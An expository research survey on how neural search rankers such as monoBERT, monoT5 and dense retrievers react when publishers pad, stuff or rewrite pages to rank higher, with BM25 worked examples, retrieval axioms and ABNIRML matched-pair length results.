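# How neural search rankers respond to pages altered by publishers to rank higher

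## Background: how rankers score text and how publishers alter it

A search engine takes a query and returns a list of documents in order of estimated relevance. It estimates relevance with a ranker, a function that takes a query and a document and returns a number. For decades most rankers counted words. Since 2019 the large search engines have also ranked with transformers, the family of neural networks that includes BERT and T5. Google, which invented BERT, confirmed in October 2019 that it had applied the model to search ranking. Microsoft reported the following month that transformers had given Bing its largest quality gains of the past year. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020), a book-length survey, describes BERT's advantage over earlier methods as robust and widely replicated.

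Researchers established that advantage on fixed collections of text, but web pages change. A page's publisher (whoever writes or controls it) can see where the page ranks, change the wording, and check its rank again. Neural rankers do not always respond sensibly to such changes. For instance, MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues found in *ABNIRML* (2022) that adding irrelevant text to a document often raised its score.

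### From query to ranked list

A large neural network takes too long to run on every document for every query, so most systems rank in stages. First, a fast method fetches a list of candidates, often the 1,000 documents that score highest on a word-counting formula called BM25. The engine looks up the query's words in an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. This takes tens of milliseconds, even at the scale of the web. A re-ranker then scores each candidate with the neural network. The simplest version sorts the candidates by these scores alone, while some systems also use the first-stage scores.

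To rank high, a publisher's page must therefore make the first stage's candidate list and then score well with the re-ranker. The re-ranker cannot promote a page that the first stage left out, and first stages do miss relevant text. Lin and colleagues report that on one standard test set, BM25's top 1,000 results contained about 75% of the relevant passages. An edit that suits the neural model but removes the query's words could drop a page from the candidates. If a page is already well within the top 1,000, though, losing some BM25 score may do no harm, because the neural model reorders the list.

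Readers tend to scan search results in order and are more likely to stop the further down they go. Vasilisky, Kurland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Content-Based Relevance Estimation in Retrieval Settings with Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations* that the top pages therefore get most of the attention, which matters most for queries with commercial intent. So publishers revise their pages after they see a ranking, a practice called search engine optimisation. Researchers call it competitive search when publishers do this repeatedly in response to each other and to the ranker. Vasilisky and colleagues contrast it with a library of books, whose authors have no clear incentive to revise their text for a higher rank.

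### What publishers change

The best-known method is keyword stuffing, in which the publisher picks a query and repeats its words in the page. Under BM25, this easily raises the page's score, whether or not the page becomes more useful. It works less well when the engine also measures document quality. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024), scores usually rise to a single peak as the publisher adds query words, then fall once the quality penalty outweighs the gain.

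Padding means adding text that does not help answer the query. The added text can be query-related or off-topic. Query-related text is on or near the query's topic, but human assessors have judged that it does not answer the query. For a question about the maximum daily dose of aspirin, a paragraph on the drug's history is query-related. Off-topic text, such as a sentence about football on the same page, has no connection with the query. The difference matters for any comparison with BM25 because query-related text often contains the query's words and off-topic text usually does not.

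A publisher can also insert promotion, such as an advertisement for a product in the middle of a passage that otherwise answers the question. Often the publisher only needs the page to keep its existing rank, which depends on how much the advertisement lowers the score the ranker gives the page.

Vasilisky and colleagues list more extensive rewrites, which include replacing passages, using more or fewer stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), changing the page's length, and shifting its whole topical focus. Many rewrites imitate pages that already rank well. In ranking competitions that Nachimovsky and Raiber ran among students, participants tended to copy from documents that had ranked highly before. Copying makes sense when the ranking function is secret, because the top-ranked page is the best available evidence of what scores well.

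Finally, publishers can use an algorithm to find small edits that a reader might not notice. The algorithm tries changes such as swapping a word for a synonym or adding a short phrase, and keeps those that raise the page's score under a particular ranker.

Publishers often combine several of these methods. The resulting page can still be coherent and well written, so Vasilisky and colleagues argue that spam classifiers and other quality filters are not a sufficient remedy. The term "content manipulation" covers any change made to a page's text to raise its rank, including changes that improve the page.

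### BM25, term by term

BM25 is the standard lexical model, meaning a ranker that scores documents by counting query words. It dates from the 1990s and is still hard to beat in places: Medić and Šnajder (2022), in *Large-scale Evaluation of Transformer-based Article Encoders on the Task of Citation Recommendation*, found that it outscored, on average across 19 scientific fields, transformer models trained specially on scientific articles. The score of a document $d$ for a query $q$ is

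$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{tf(t,d)\cdot(k_1+1)}{tf(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\cdot\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $t$ that occur in both the query and the document. Other words in the document affect the score only by making the document longer.

The first factor, $\text{idf}(t)$, is the inverse document frequency, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. Lin and colleagues write it as $\log\frac{N-df(t)+0.5}{df(t)+0.5}$, where $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $df(t)$ is the number that contain the word. This is negative for a word found in more than half the documents. Medić and Šnajder give a common variant that adds 1 inside the logarithm to keep the weight positive. With natural logarithms, a word that occurs in roughly one in seven or eight documents has a weight of 2.

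The fraction accounts for repetition and document length. Here $tf(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document. As it grows, the fraction approaches a limit of $k_1+1$, so each repetition adds less than the one before. The parameter $k_1$ sets how quickly these additions shrink. The document's length is $l_d$, and the average length across the collection is $L$. The parameter $b$ sets how much length matters, from no effect at $b=0$ to full effect at $b=1$.

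Take a query of one word with an inverse document frequency of 2, in a collection where the average passage has 60 words, and set $k_1=1.2$ and $b=0.75$. A 60-word passage contains the query word twice. Its length is exactly average, so the bracket equals 1 and the score is

$$2\cdot\frac{2\cdot 2.2}{2+1.2}=2.75$$

Now the publisher adds a 20-word off-topic sentence. The passage has 80 words, the bracket becomes $0.25+0.75\cdot\frac{80}{60}=1.25$, and the score drops to $2\cdot\frac{4.4}{3.5}\approx 2.51$. But suppose that one of those 20 words happens to be the query word. The count is then 3, and the score rises to $2\cdot\frac{6.6}{4.5}\approx 2.93$, above where it started. The same arithmetic for some other edits gives:

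| Edit to the 60-word passage | Uses of query word | Length | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 60 | 2.75 |
| Add a 20-word sentence without the query word | 2 | 80 | 2.51 |
| Add a 20-word sentence with the query word once | 3 | 80 | 2.93 |
| Add the query word alone, once | 3 | 61 | 3.13 |
| Add the query word alone, five times | 7 | 65 | 3.72 |
| Paste in the whole passage a second time | 4 | 120 | 2.89 |
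| Replace one use of the query word with a synonym | 1 | 60 | 2.00 |

The length part of the denominator is $K = k_1(1-b+b\,l_d/L)$. A word's contribution depends only on the ratio $tf/K$, so added text raises it exactly when $tf$ grows by a larger percentage than $K$. The 20-word sentence increases $K$ by 25%, from 1.2 to 1.5, while its one extra use of the query word increases $tf$ by 50%. With that single extra use, the sentence would raise the score only if it were shorter than 40 words. If the passage had already contained the query word ten times, one more use would have increased $tf$ by only 10%, and the same 20-word sentence would have lowered the score.

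Padding is less effective for longer queries because the added length lowers the contribution of every matching word, while the added use raises that of only one. If the query has two words, each with a weight of 2 and each present twice, the passage starts at 5.50. Adding the 20-word sentence containing one of those words lowers the score slightly, to about 5.45.

BM25 penalises text without query words, but it may score a passage higher for including a sentence that contains them, even if an assessor has good reason to judge that sentence irrelevant. When an experiment adds "non-relevant" text and compares neural models with BM25, the results therefore depend on how many query words the added text contains, which explains several disagreements between studies.

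### The axioms TFC1 and LNC1

A retrieval axiom is a rule about how a document's score should change when the document changes in a stated way. The two axioms that matter most here come from *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics* (Fang, Tao and Zhai, 2004). Let $f(d,q)$ be the score of document $d$ for query $q$, $c(w,d)$ the number of times the word $w$ occurs in $d$, and $|d|$ the length of $d$.

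TFC1, a term frequency constraint, is the rule that more query words should mean a higher score. For a query with the single word $w$:

$$\text{if } |d_1|=|d_2| \text{ and } c(w,d_1)>c(w,d_2), \text{ then } f(d_1,q)>f(d_2,q)$$

LNC1, a length normalisation constraint, is the rule that adding a word from outside the query should not raise the score:

$$\text{if } d_2 \text{ is } d_1 \text{ plus one or more uses of some } w'\notin q, \text{ then } f(d_1,q)\geq f(d_2,q)$$

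Câmara and Hauff's summary of LNC1 in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics* (2022) requires the score to decrease, whereas the formal statement in *Two-Stage Document Length Normalization for Information Retrieval* (2015) requires only that it not increase. The weaker version seems better, because a document with no query words has a BM25 score of zero, which padding cannot lower.

BM25 satisfies both axioms at the usual settings (and with positive word weights), even though padding raised the score of the passage above from 2.75 to 2.93. Adding the query word alone raises the score to 3.13, and adding the other 19 words then lowers it to 2.93, as LNC1 requires. A third axiom, TF-LNC, as defined in *Toward the Understanding of Deep Text Matching Models for Information Retrieval* (2021), requires the score to rise when a document grows only by extra query words. None of the three axioms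 covers the addition of a sentence with one query word and 19 others, so a neural ranker that scores such a passage higher has not broken LNC1.

The strict preconditions are also hard to meet in practice, because real documents seldom have exactly the same length. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) relaxed TFC1 to accept pairs whose lengths differ by up to 10%, required a difference of at least 10% in term frequency, and summed the counts over all the query's words. Other researchers relax the axioms differently, so two studies of "TFC1" can test somewhat different conditions.

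It is also unclear that a good ranker should always obey these rules. Suppose someone asks how tall a mountain is, and the publisher adds a sentence that gives the height in metres without repeating any word of the question. Under LNC1, the score must not rise, even though the passage now answers the question. The axioms make sense for a system that can only count words. When a neural model violates one, it is using something other than word counts, and it takes further evidence to tell whether it is using meaning or an exploitable quirk.

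### How neural rankers turn text into a score

The model known as monoBERT is a cross-encoder, a neural ranker that processes the query and the document together. Its name comes from *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019), where Nogueira and colleagues treat ranking as a yes-or-no classification of one candidate at a time. The input is a single sequence: a start marker, the query, a separator, the passage and another separator. BERT splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes for each token a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on all the other tokens in the sequence. Any word in the passage can therefore affect how the network represents any word in the query, and the other way round. monoBERT keeps only the final vector at the start marker, $T$, and feeds it through one small layer with two outputs:

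$$s=\text{softmax}(TW+v)_1$$

$W$ and $v$ are learned weights, and the softmax function turns the two outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. The score $s$ is the probability of the class "relevant". Researchers start from a pretrained BERT and train all its weights on labelled examples, so that $s$ moves towards 1 for relevant passages and towards 0 for the rest.

monoT5 reaches the same kind of score by another route. T5 is a model that takes text in and generates text out. Its input here contains the query and the passage with short labels in front of them, and researchers train it to produce the word "true" if the passage is relevant and "false" if it is not. At ranking time nobody needs the generated word. The system takes the raw values $z$ that the model assigns to the two words at the first step of its output, and computes

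$$s=\frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}}+e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

A dense retriever encodes the query and the document separately, each into a vector of typically hundreds of numbers, and compares them with a simple operation such as the inner product, $s=\eta_q(q)\cdot\eta_d(d)$, where $\eta_q$ and $\eta_d$ are the encoders. Since the document's vector does not depend on the query, the engine can compute it in advance and search millions of vectors quickly, so a dense retriever can replace BM25 as the first stage. However, the same document vector has to serve every possible query. An added sentence therefore changes the vector used for all queries, while a cross-encoder can in principle discount the sentence depending on the query. Padding might therefore dilute a document more under a dense retriever, though the design alone does not settle this.

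The scoring formulas for monoBERT, monoT5 and dense retrievers do not include the document's length, whereas BM25 has $l_d$ in its denominator and a parameter that sets its weight. Some dense retrievers use cosine similarity, whose "length normalisation" refers to the length of the vectors, not the number of words. If a neural ranker scores a padded passage lower, it does so because of weights it learned from examples.

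Standard training gives a neural ranker little direct reason to penalize padding. monoBERT's training objective considers one passage at a time, labeled relevant or non-relevant. A passage that answers the question in its first sentence and then rambles can get the same label as one that answers and stops. The standard versions of monoBERT and monoT5 are not trained on comparisons that rank a padded copy of a passage below the original. *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models* (2019) added comparisons of this sort by altering documents during training in line with retrieval axioms.

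Page length can affect the score because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, including the query and the markers. The simplest way to handle longer inputs is to cut off the excess. Text beyond the cut has no effect on the score, and text inserted near the top of a long page can push original content past it. Short passages rarely exceed the limit.

### MS MARCO, TREC Deep Learning and nDCG

Most of the research on these rankers uses one collection, MS MARCO, which Microsoft first released in 2016. Its passage version has 8.8 million extracts from web pages, averaging 56 words each, so a 20-word addition makes a typical passage about a third longer. The queries are questions that people typed into Bing. About 503,000 of them are for training, and human annotators marked an average of one passage per query as relevant. The non-relevant training examples come from BM25's results for the same query.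 They tend to share words with the query, so a model cannot tell them from the relevant passages by word overlap alone. Nobody has checked most of these examples, so some may be relevant.

One marked passage per query is little evidence for judging a whole ranked list. The TREC 2019 Deep Learning track, part of a long-running series of evaluations that the US standards institute NIST organises, used the same 8.8 million passages but collected many more judgements per query. NIST's assessors graded results for 43 queries from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (best), making 9,260 judgements, or about 215 per query. Studies of manipulation often rely on this set because it gives researchers passages that a person has read and judged irrelevant, though 43 queries is a small sample.

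With graded judgements the standard measure of a ranked list is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each result earns a gain that depends on its grade, and the gain shrinks with its position $i$ in the list:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_i\frac{2^{\text{rel}_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing a ranking's DCG by that of the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. The commonly used nDCG@10 counts only the first ten results, about one page on a desktop search engine. On the 43 queries from 2019, Lin and colleagues report 0.506 for BM25 and 0.738 for monoBERT re-ranking BM25's candidates. This large gap explains why search companies would accept some odd behaviour from neural models.

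Suppose only three passages are relevant to a query, with grades 3, 2 and 1, and the ranker puts them at the top in that order. The DCG is $7+1.89+0.5=9.39$, and nDCG is 1. If a publisher then alters a passage of grade 0 so that it ranks first, the other three each move down one place, the DCG falls to 6.35, and nDCG falls to 0.68.

Other manipulations do not change nDCG. When padding lifts one grade-2 passage over another, the score stays the same, although one publisher has gained a place and another has lost one. A researcher who edits a passage also has to decide whether its old grade still holds, because the assessors graded the original and the usual convention treats unjudged text as non-relevant. For both reasons, studies of manipulation often compare the altered document directly with its original, by checking which one the ranker scores higher or counting how many places the document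 moves.

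## Matched document pairs: separating the effect of length from the effect of content

Padding changes both the length and the content of a document, so a neural ranker might score a padded passage higher because of either or both. If length is the only reason, any filler would help a publisher, and a search engine could correct the problem with a penalty on word count, roughly as BM25 does. But if the content of the added words matters, some padding will work better than other padding, and a length penalty alone will not fix the problem.

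One way to separate the effect of length from the effect of content is to compare existing documents. A researcher takes two passages for the same query that are alike in some important respect but differ in length, and checks which one the ranker scores higher. With enough pairs, the other differences between the passages might average out, but this isn't guaranteed.

### How ABNIRML turns pairs into a probe score

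MacAvaney and colleagues built the ABNIRML framework to run many comparisons of this kind. Their "measure and match" method starts from passages that assessors have already judged. The researchers measure several traits of each passage, then pair up passages that match on one trait (the control) and differ on another (the variable). When length is the variable, they count each passage's words without stopwords and use one of three controls:

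- the relevance grade
- the number of times each query word occurs
- overlap, which is the share of the passage's words that are query words

Let $R(q,d)$ be the ranker's score, and let $d_1$ be the longer passage of a pair and $d_2$ the shorter one. Each pair then counts as a vote for the longer passage, a vote for the shorter one, or neither:

$$\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)>\delta\\ -1 & \text{if } R(q,d_1)-R(q,d_2)<-\delta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

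The probe score is the average over the set $S$ of all pairs:

$$s=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,d_1,d_2)\in S}\text{eff}(q,d_1,d_2)$$

The threshold $\delta$ is needed because a tiny gap between two scores seldom changes the order of a real results list. Each ranker needs its own threshold because rankers score on different scales. MacAvaney and colleagues ran every ranker on the 43 TREC Deep Learning queries and set its $\delta$ to the median gap between neighbouring results in the top ten. A difference larger than $\delta$ would therefore be enough to swap two neighbours about half the time.

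Suppose the nine gaps in a ranker's top ten are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.5, so the median is 0.4. Suppose also that in five matched pairs, the longer passage's score minus the shorter one's is +1.2, +0.6, +0.1, −0.3 and −0.9. The votes are +1, +1, 0, 0 and −1, so the probe score is $1/5=+0.20$.

The same +0.20 could also come from a ranker that scores the longer passage higher in 60% of pairs and the shorter one higher in 40%, or from one that scores both equally in 80% of pairs and the longer one higher in the rest. Similarly, a score near zero can mean that length hardly matters, or that extra length raises the score a lot in some pairs and lowers it a lot in others.

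### Length results on TREC Deep Learning and ANTIQUE

MacAvaney and colleagues used TREC Deep Learning and a second test set, ANTIQUE, whose 200 test questions are more open-ended and have about 33 judged answers each. The table includes BM25, monoBERT and two sizes of T5. It also includes EPIC, which weights every word in its vocabulary for each document, and two dense retrievers: ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token, and ANCE, which keeps one per document. Positive scores mean the ranker favoured the longer passage.

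| Test set | Held equal | BM25 | monoBERT | T5-base | T5-large | EPIC | ColBERT | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL | Relevance grade | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TREC DL | Query-word counts | −0.14 | −0.09 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.15 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| TREC DL | Overlap | +0.51 | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| ANTIQUE | Relevance grade | +0.04 | −0.07 | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.22 | +0.17 | +0.23 |
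| ANTIQUE | Query-word counts | −0.47 | −0.13 | +0.03 | +0.19 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.24 |
| ANTIQUE | Overlap | +0.67 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.17 | +0.35 | +0.21 | +0.28 |

In the overlap rows, the longer passage always has more query words, so these rows don't really measure the effect of length. For example, a 40-word passage needs four query words to have the same overlap as a 20-word passage with two. BM25 scores passages with more query words higher, hence its +0.51 and +0.67. Pairs with equal query-word counts come closest to padding a passage with words that aren't in the query, and they correspond roughly to the axiom LNC1.

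On TREC Deep Learning, the neural rankers' scores for the effect of length ranged from −0.15 to +0.06 when relevance or query-word counts were held equal. These scores are small compared with the effect of query words. When MacAvaney and colleagues held length equal and let query-word counts vary, monoBERT scored +0.54 and T5-large +0.53 in favour of the passage with more query words. They concluded that length alone probably does not explain why adding a non-relevant sentence raised neural scores.

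The ANTIQUE results make that conclusion less secure. With relevance held equal, T5-large scored +0.17 and ANCE +0.23, and holding query-word counts equal instead barely changed either score. If no pairs were neutral, +0.23 would mean that the longer passage won about 61% of the time. ANCE scored +0.41 for an added non-relevant sentence on the same test set, so length could plausibly account for part of that effect. The two scores are not directly comparable, however, because the matched passages can differ in length by much more or less than a sentence. monoBERT slightly favoured shorter passages on both test sets. For monoBERT, both test sets therefore support the claim that length is not the cause, but for T5-large, EPIC, ColBERT and ANCE, only TREC Deep Learning does.

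The test sets may differ because relevance grades are coarse. Two ANTIQUE answers can have the same grade even though the longer one explains more, and a ranker that rewards the explanation would appear to reward length. MS MARCO, the source of the TREC passages, may also be unusual. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) trained a simple classifier on a dense retriever's document vectors to estimate how likely a document is to be labelled relevant when the query is unknown. Longer documents tended to have higher estimates in ten of the eleven collections they examined, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.45. The exception was MS MARCO, at −0.01. They did not test ANTIQUE, but if the pattern extends to it, a near-zero length effect on MS MARCO passages is not good evidence that the effect is small on other text.

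The BM25 column helps in interpreting the others. When two passages contain each query word equally often, BM25 should almost never score the longer one higher, yet its probe score on TREC Deep Learning is only −0.14. Presumably the difference in BM25 scores was smaller than $\delta$ in most of the pairs. An earlier version of MacAvaney and colleagues' paper also matched pairs on the total number of query words, without requiring equal counts for each word. On those pairs, BM25 scored −0.35, against −0.07 for monoBERT and +0.04 for T5. The neural models had no length penalty comparable to BM25's, even where they did not favor longer passages.

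Small differences in the table deserve little weight. The relevance-matched comparison on TREC Deep Learning has so many pairs (515,401) that even T5-large's score of 0.00 is statistically significant. But these pairs all come from 43 queries and about 9,260 judged passages, so the same passages appear in many pairs. Retraining gives a better estimate of the noise. When MacAvaney and colleagues trained five copies each of monoBERT and EPIC with different random seeds, scores on matched-pair probes had an average standard deviation of about 0.035. Some scores differ by more than that between the two versions of the paper. On the same 88,582 pairs with equal query-word counts, T5 scored +0.13 in the earlier version, while T5-base scored +0.01 in the final one, and EPIC went from +0.03 to −0.15. The earlier version set $\delta$ from different queries, but monoBERT's score did not change, so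 the trained models may have differed too.

### Axiom tests on document pairs

Câmara and Hauff, in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, used document pairs to test nine retrieval axioms. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on web pages cut to their first 512 tokens, and compared it with query likelihood, another lexical model. For most axioms, they took the top 100 pages for each query, found the pairs that met the axiom's conditions, and counted how often each ranker ordered them as the axiom requires. Any difference in score counted, however small, and a ranker that ordered pairs at random would be right 50% of the time.

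Query likelihood satisfied TFC1, the rule that more query words should raise a page's score, in 99% of pairs, and DistilBERT did so in 61%. On LNC1, both models scored 50% over 14.5 million pairs. Query likelihood should have scored close to 100%, because its formula lowers a page's score whenever the page gains words from outside the query. Its result shows that something was wrong with the pairs, so the LNC1 test does not prove that BERT ignores length. Strictly, LNC1 applies only to two pages with identical query-word counts where one has an extra word, and it is hard to believe that ordinary web pages would yield 14.5 million such pairs.

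*Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models* (Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2024) had the same problem. It tested LNC1 on real pairs with loosened conditions, and BM25's rankings matched the axiom only 37.8% of the time, less often than those of any of the five neural retrievers (47.8% to 55.3%). BM25 satisfies LNC1 by construction, so the loosened pairs were probably not measuring the axiom. A minimum score difference between the paired documents might have helped in both studies. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* combined 20 axioms to predict how rankers order pairs, and the predictions were good when the two scores were far apart but poor when they were close. Causal tests of LNC1, which intervene inside the model, do not need matched pairs.

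The axiom LNC2 gives clearer results because researchers test it by editing documents. It states that repeating a document's full text several times should not lower its score. Câmara and Hauff repeated pages up to the 512-token limit, 2.6 times on average, and query likelihood obeyed the axiom in every case. DistilBERT almost always scored the repeated version lower; they report its agreement with the axiom as 6% in their text and zero in their table. Thakur and colleagues repeated documents in the same way and found 99.6% agreement for BM25. Agreement was 75% for CITADEL+ (which keeps several vectors per document, like ColBERT), 61% for SPLADEv2 (which weights vocabulary words, like EPIC), and between 35% and 42% for three dense retrievers with one vector per document.

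When a page's text was repeated in full, DistilBERT and the single-vector retrievers mostly scored it lower. This is probably the best evidence that length by itself does not raise neural scores, though whole-page repetition is rare in training data and the models may treat it oddly. The lower scores are not obviously a fault. Câmara and Hauff point out that a second copy gives the reader no new information, so a ranker has no good reason to reward it.

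### Very short texts in Touché 2020

Thakur and colleagues studied why neural retrievers score lower than BM25 on Touché 2020, a collection of 382,545 arguments from debating websites. It has 49 queries, such as "Should bottled water be banned?" BM25's nDCG@10 was 0.367, while that of the dense retriever TAS-B was 0.162.

The neural retrievers returned very short texts. BM25's top ten results averaged over 600 words, while every neural retriever's averaged under 350. For 59% of queries, TAS-B's first result was shorter than 20 words and was either non-relevant or unjudged. This never happened with BM25. For a query about whether to privatise social security, the first result from DRAGON+, another dense retriever, had a fitting title, but its entire text was "Pass".

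That example also suggests why shortness is only part of the explanation. Every entry in Touché 2020 has a title stating a conclusion, and the title often repeats the query almost word for word. If the body of such an entry is one word long, nearly all of the entry matches the query. In ABNIRML's terms, the short entries had much higher overlap, and nobody controlled for it. Removing the titles and entries with bodies under 20 words raised nDCG@10 to 0.306 for TAS-B and 0.467 for BM25. After the researchers added judgements for previously unassessed results, TAS-B reached 0.682 and BM25 0.785, so the neural retrievers remained behind even without the very short texts.

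Neural models therefore appear to favour short texts on Touché 2020 and long ones on ANTIQUE. The models differ as well as the collections, and Thakur and colleagues tested only first-stage retrievers, so their results may not apply to cross-encoders such as monoBERT. Still, neural rankers seem unlikely to share a general preference for long documents that could explain the effects of padding.

### Varying the text around a fixed answer

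Some studies keep the useful part of a document the same and vary the text around it. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built 250 questions from a collection of Wikipedia-based texts in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For a question about where someone was born, one document was just the sentence giving the birthplace. The other was that sentence followed by the rest of the text, minus any sentences that named the person. The dense retrievers scored the single sentence higher. Extra text lowered the score in this test, whereas a single added sentence raised ANCE's score in ABNIRML. The two tests added different amounts of text. They also started from different documents, and added text can make a mediocre passage look more on-topic but can't do the same for a sentence that only states the answer.

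Fayyaz and colleagues then added two sentences to each document. The sentences added to one document named the person, while those added to the other did not, and none of them contained the answer. The retrievers scored the document with the extra mentions higher. Length is an unlikely explanation because both documents had three sentences, though the researchers did not match the number of words.

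In one test, ABNIRML compares news summaries with full articles, using the headline as the query. The results depend heavily on the source. With one-sentence BBC summaries, monoBERT and ANCE both favoured the summary (+0.49 and +0.47). With longer Daily Mail summaries, both favoured the full article (−0.26 and −0.56). With CNN summaries, retraining monoBERT with another random seed could change its score from +0.15 to −0.42. Summaries are shorter than their articles, but they also leave things out and use different words. Judging by these results, those other differences seem to matter more than length.

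Researchers can also equalize length by padding every document. *MultiConIR* (2025) measured how often a model ranked the document that met more of a query's conditions above one that met fewer. When the researchers padded all documents to 512 words, and then to 1,024, the models became worse at telling the documents apart, and the re-rankers lost more accuracy than the retrievers. That is surprising because a cross-encoder, unlike a dense retriever, can in principle discount padding for each query. Since the experiment compared only documents that were both padded, it doesn't show whether a publisher could raise one document's rank by padding it.

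Large language models used as re-rankers also have problems with length. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) collected over 4,000 cases in which the relevant document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. GPT-4, prompted to rank the documents, put the short relevant document above the long irrelevant one 67% of the time. A method that adds up attention from all of Llama-3.1 8B's attention heads (the components that decide which words influence which) did so only 31% of the time, rising to 59% after calibration. Methods that use only selected heads reached 68% and 69% after calibration. The improvement from 31% to 59% suggests that much of the all-heads method's failure came from how it computed scores. But we can't tell how many of the remaining errors were caused by length without a matching set of equally long documents.

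### Whether the preference for LLM-written text is a length effect

Publishers can also have a large language model (LLM) rewrite a page, which changes its wording throughout. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that contain human-written passages and LLM rewrites with the same meaning. They measured each source's share of the top five places, giving higher places more weight, and subtracted the LLM share from the human share. A result of −0.10 means that LLM text had a weighted share of 55% and human text had 45%.

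The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured LLM text on all 14 datasets, while the other eight showed no consistent preference. Training appears to be responsible. Fine-tuning the retriever Contriever on MS MARCO's relevance labels lowered its score on that dataset from +0.280, which strongly favours human text, to +0.012. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a similarity in style. Passages labelled relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection, and LLM rewrites are more predictable than human originals. But predictability correlates only very weakly with retrieval scores (between −0.02 and −0.03), so other features of style must matter too.

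The LLM rewrites were also shorter than the originals on most datasets, by up to 19%, and dense retrievers often favour short text. So the researchers prompted another LLM to write new versions with the same meaning but about 10% longer than the originals. The new versions were 3% to 45% longer, depending on the dataset.

Across the 70 combinations of the five retrievers and 14 datasets, the average score moved closer to zero, from about −0.105 to −0.047. Scores still favoured LLM text in 64 combinations, but only 34 of those results were statistically significant, and five combinations now significantly favoured human text. The amount of lengthening does not reliably predict the outcome. All five retrievers still favoured LLM text on a dataset of climate claims where the new versions were 24% longer, but none had a significant preference on a dataset of Wikipedia entries where they were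 45% longer.

Length therefore seems to explain some of the preference but not all of it, and a publisher could gain from an LLM rewrite even if it made the page longer. How much length explains is less clear, because the longer versions came from a different LLM (Qwen2.5 instead of Llama 2) and a change of style could have caused part of the reduction. Having the same LLM write shorter, equally long and longer versions of each passage would have settled this.

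### Why editing one document is the stronger test

Matched pairs have the advantage of using real text, but two passages that match on one trait differ in many others. The longer one may be better written, more detailed, or by a different kind of author. Matching on more traits reduces these differences. Valentini and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs with high estimated relevance and matched each to a low-estimate paragraph on ten measures, including length, rarity of vocabulary and density of names. One pair had 106 content words about a railway museum and 104 about a commercial building in Iowa. The neural retrievers still found the high-estimate paragraphs much more easily, while the gap was considerably smaller for BM25. Length cannot explain the difference, but the paragraphs' subjects might, and an LLM wrote separate queries for each paragraph, so the queries also differed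 within each pair.

The judged passages also have a selection problem that more matching would not solve. Assessors mostly judge passages that some ranking system has already retrieved. A long passage with few query words needs some other merit to be retrieved, so the long passages in the judged set may be better than long passages in general.

Most importantly, matched pairs do not directly test what happens when a publisher pads a page. Writers usually produce longer passages because they have more to say. Padding adds length without that reason, and a ranker could respond quite differently to the two. Editing a single document tests padding directly, although MacAvaney and colleagues warn that edited text may not resemble documents seen in practice. An editing test also needs its own control for length, which simply inserting text does not provide.

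| Design | What stays the same | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of documents | The traits the researcher measured | Every trait nobody measured |
| Insert one sentence | The original text | The sentence's length or its content |
| Repeat the whole document | The information | Length or the repetition itself |
| Rewrite under a word cap | The maximum length | Wording, and any growth below the cap |
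| Lengthen a rewrite | The meaning, roughly | Length or style |
| Insert different sentences of equal length | The original text and the final length | The content of the inserted sentence |
| Replace a sentence at equal length | The length and the rest of the text | The new content or the loss of the old |

A word cap does not hold document length constant. If a competition allows up to 150 words, a publisher can more than double a 60-word passage, so researchers would still need to report how much each document grew.

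Inserting different sentences of equal length is a cleaner test. Let $x$ and $y$ be two sentences with the same number of words, and let $d+x$ be the document with $x$ added at a fixed position. The scores give

$$[R(q,d+x)-R(q,d)]-[R(q,d+y)-R(q,d)]=R(q,d+x)-R(q,d+y)$$

The two documents in a matched pair have the same final length, so any effect that depends only on that length cancels when their scores are subtracted. In the earlier BM25 example, the 60-word passage scored 2.75. Adding a 20-word sentence without the query word lowered the score to 2.51, while adding one with the query word raised it to 2.93. The two longer passages are equally long, so the 0.42 difference between them comes from the query word. The drop from 2.75 to 2.51 is BM25's length penalty. The effect of length is harder to isolate for a neural ranker, because any real sentence added to the passage also adds content.

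A good experiment would insert four kinds of 20-word sentence into the same passage: off-topic text, query-related text without any query words, query-related text with them, and a sentence repeated from the passage itself. Length would be the likely cause if all four raised the score by about the same amount, and content if only the query-related sentences did. The sentences should match in tokens as well as words, and the passages should be short enough that the ranker doesn't cut off any text. Using many sentences of each kind and several training seeds would also help, because ABNIRML's scores for edited text varied three to five times as much between retrained models as its scores for matched pairs did.

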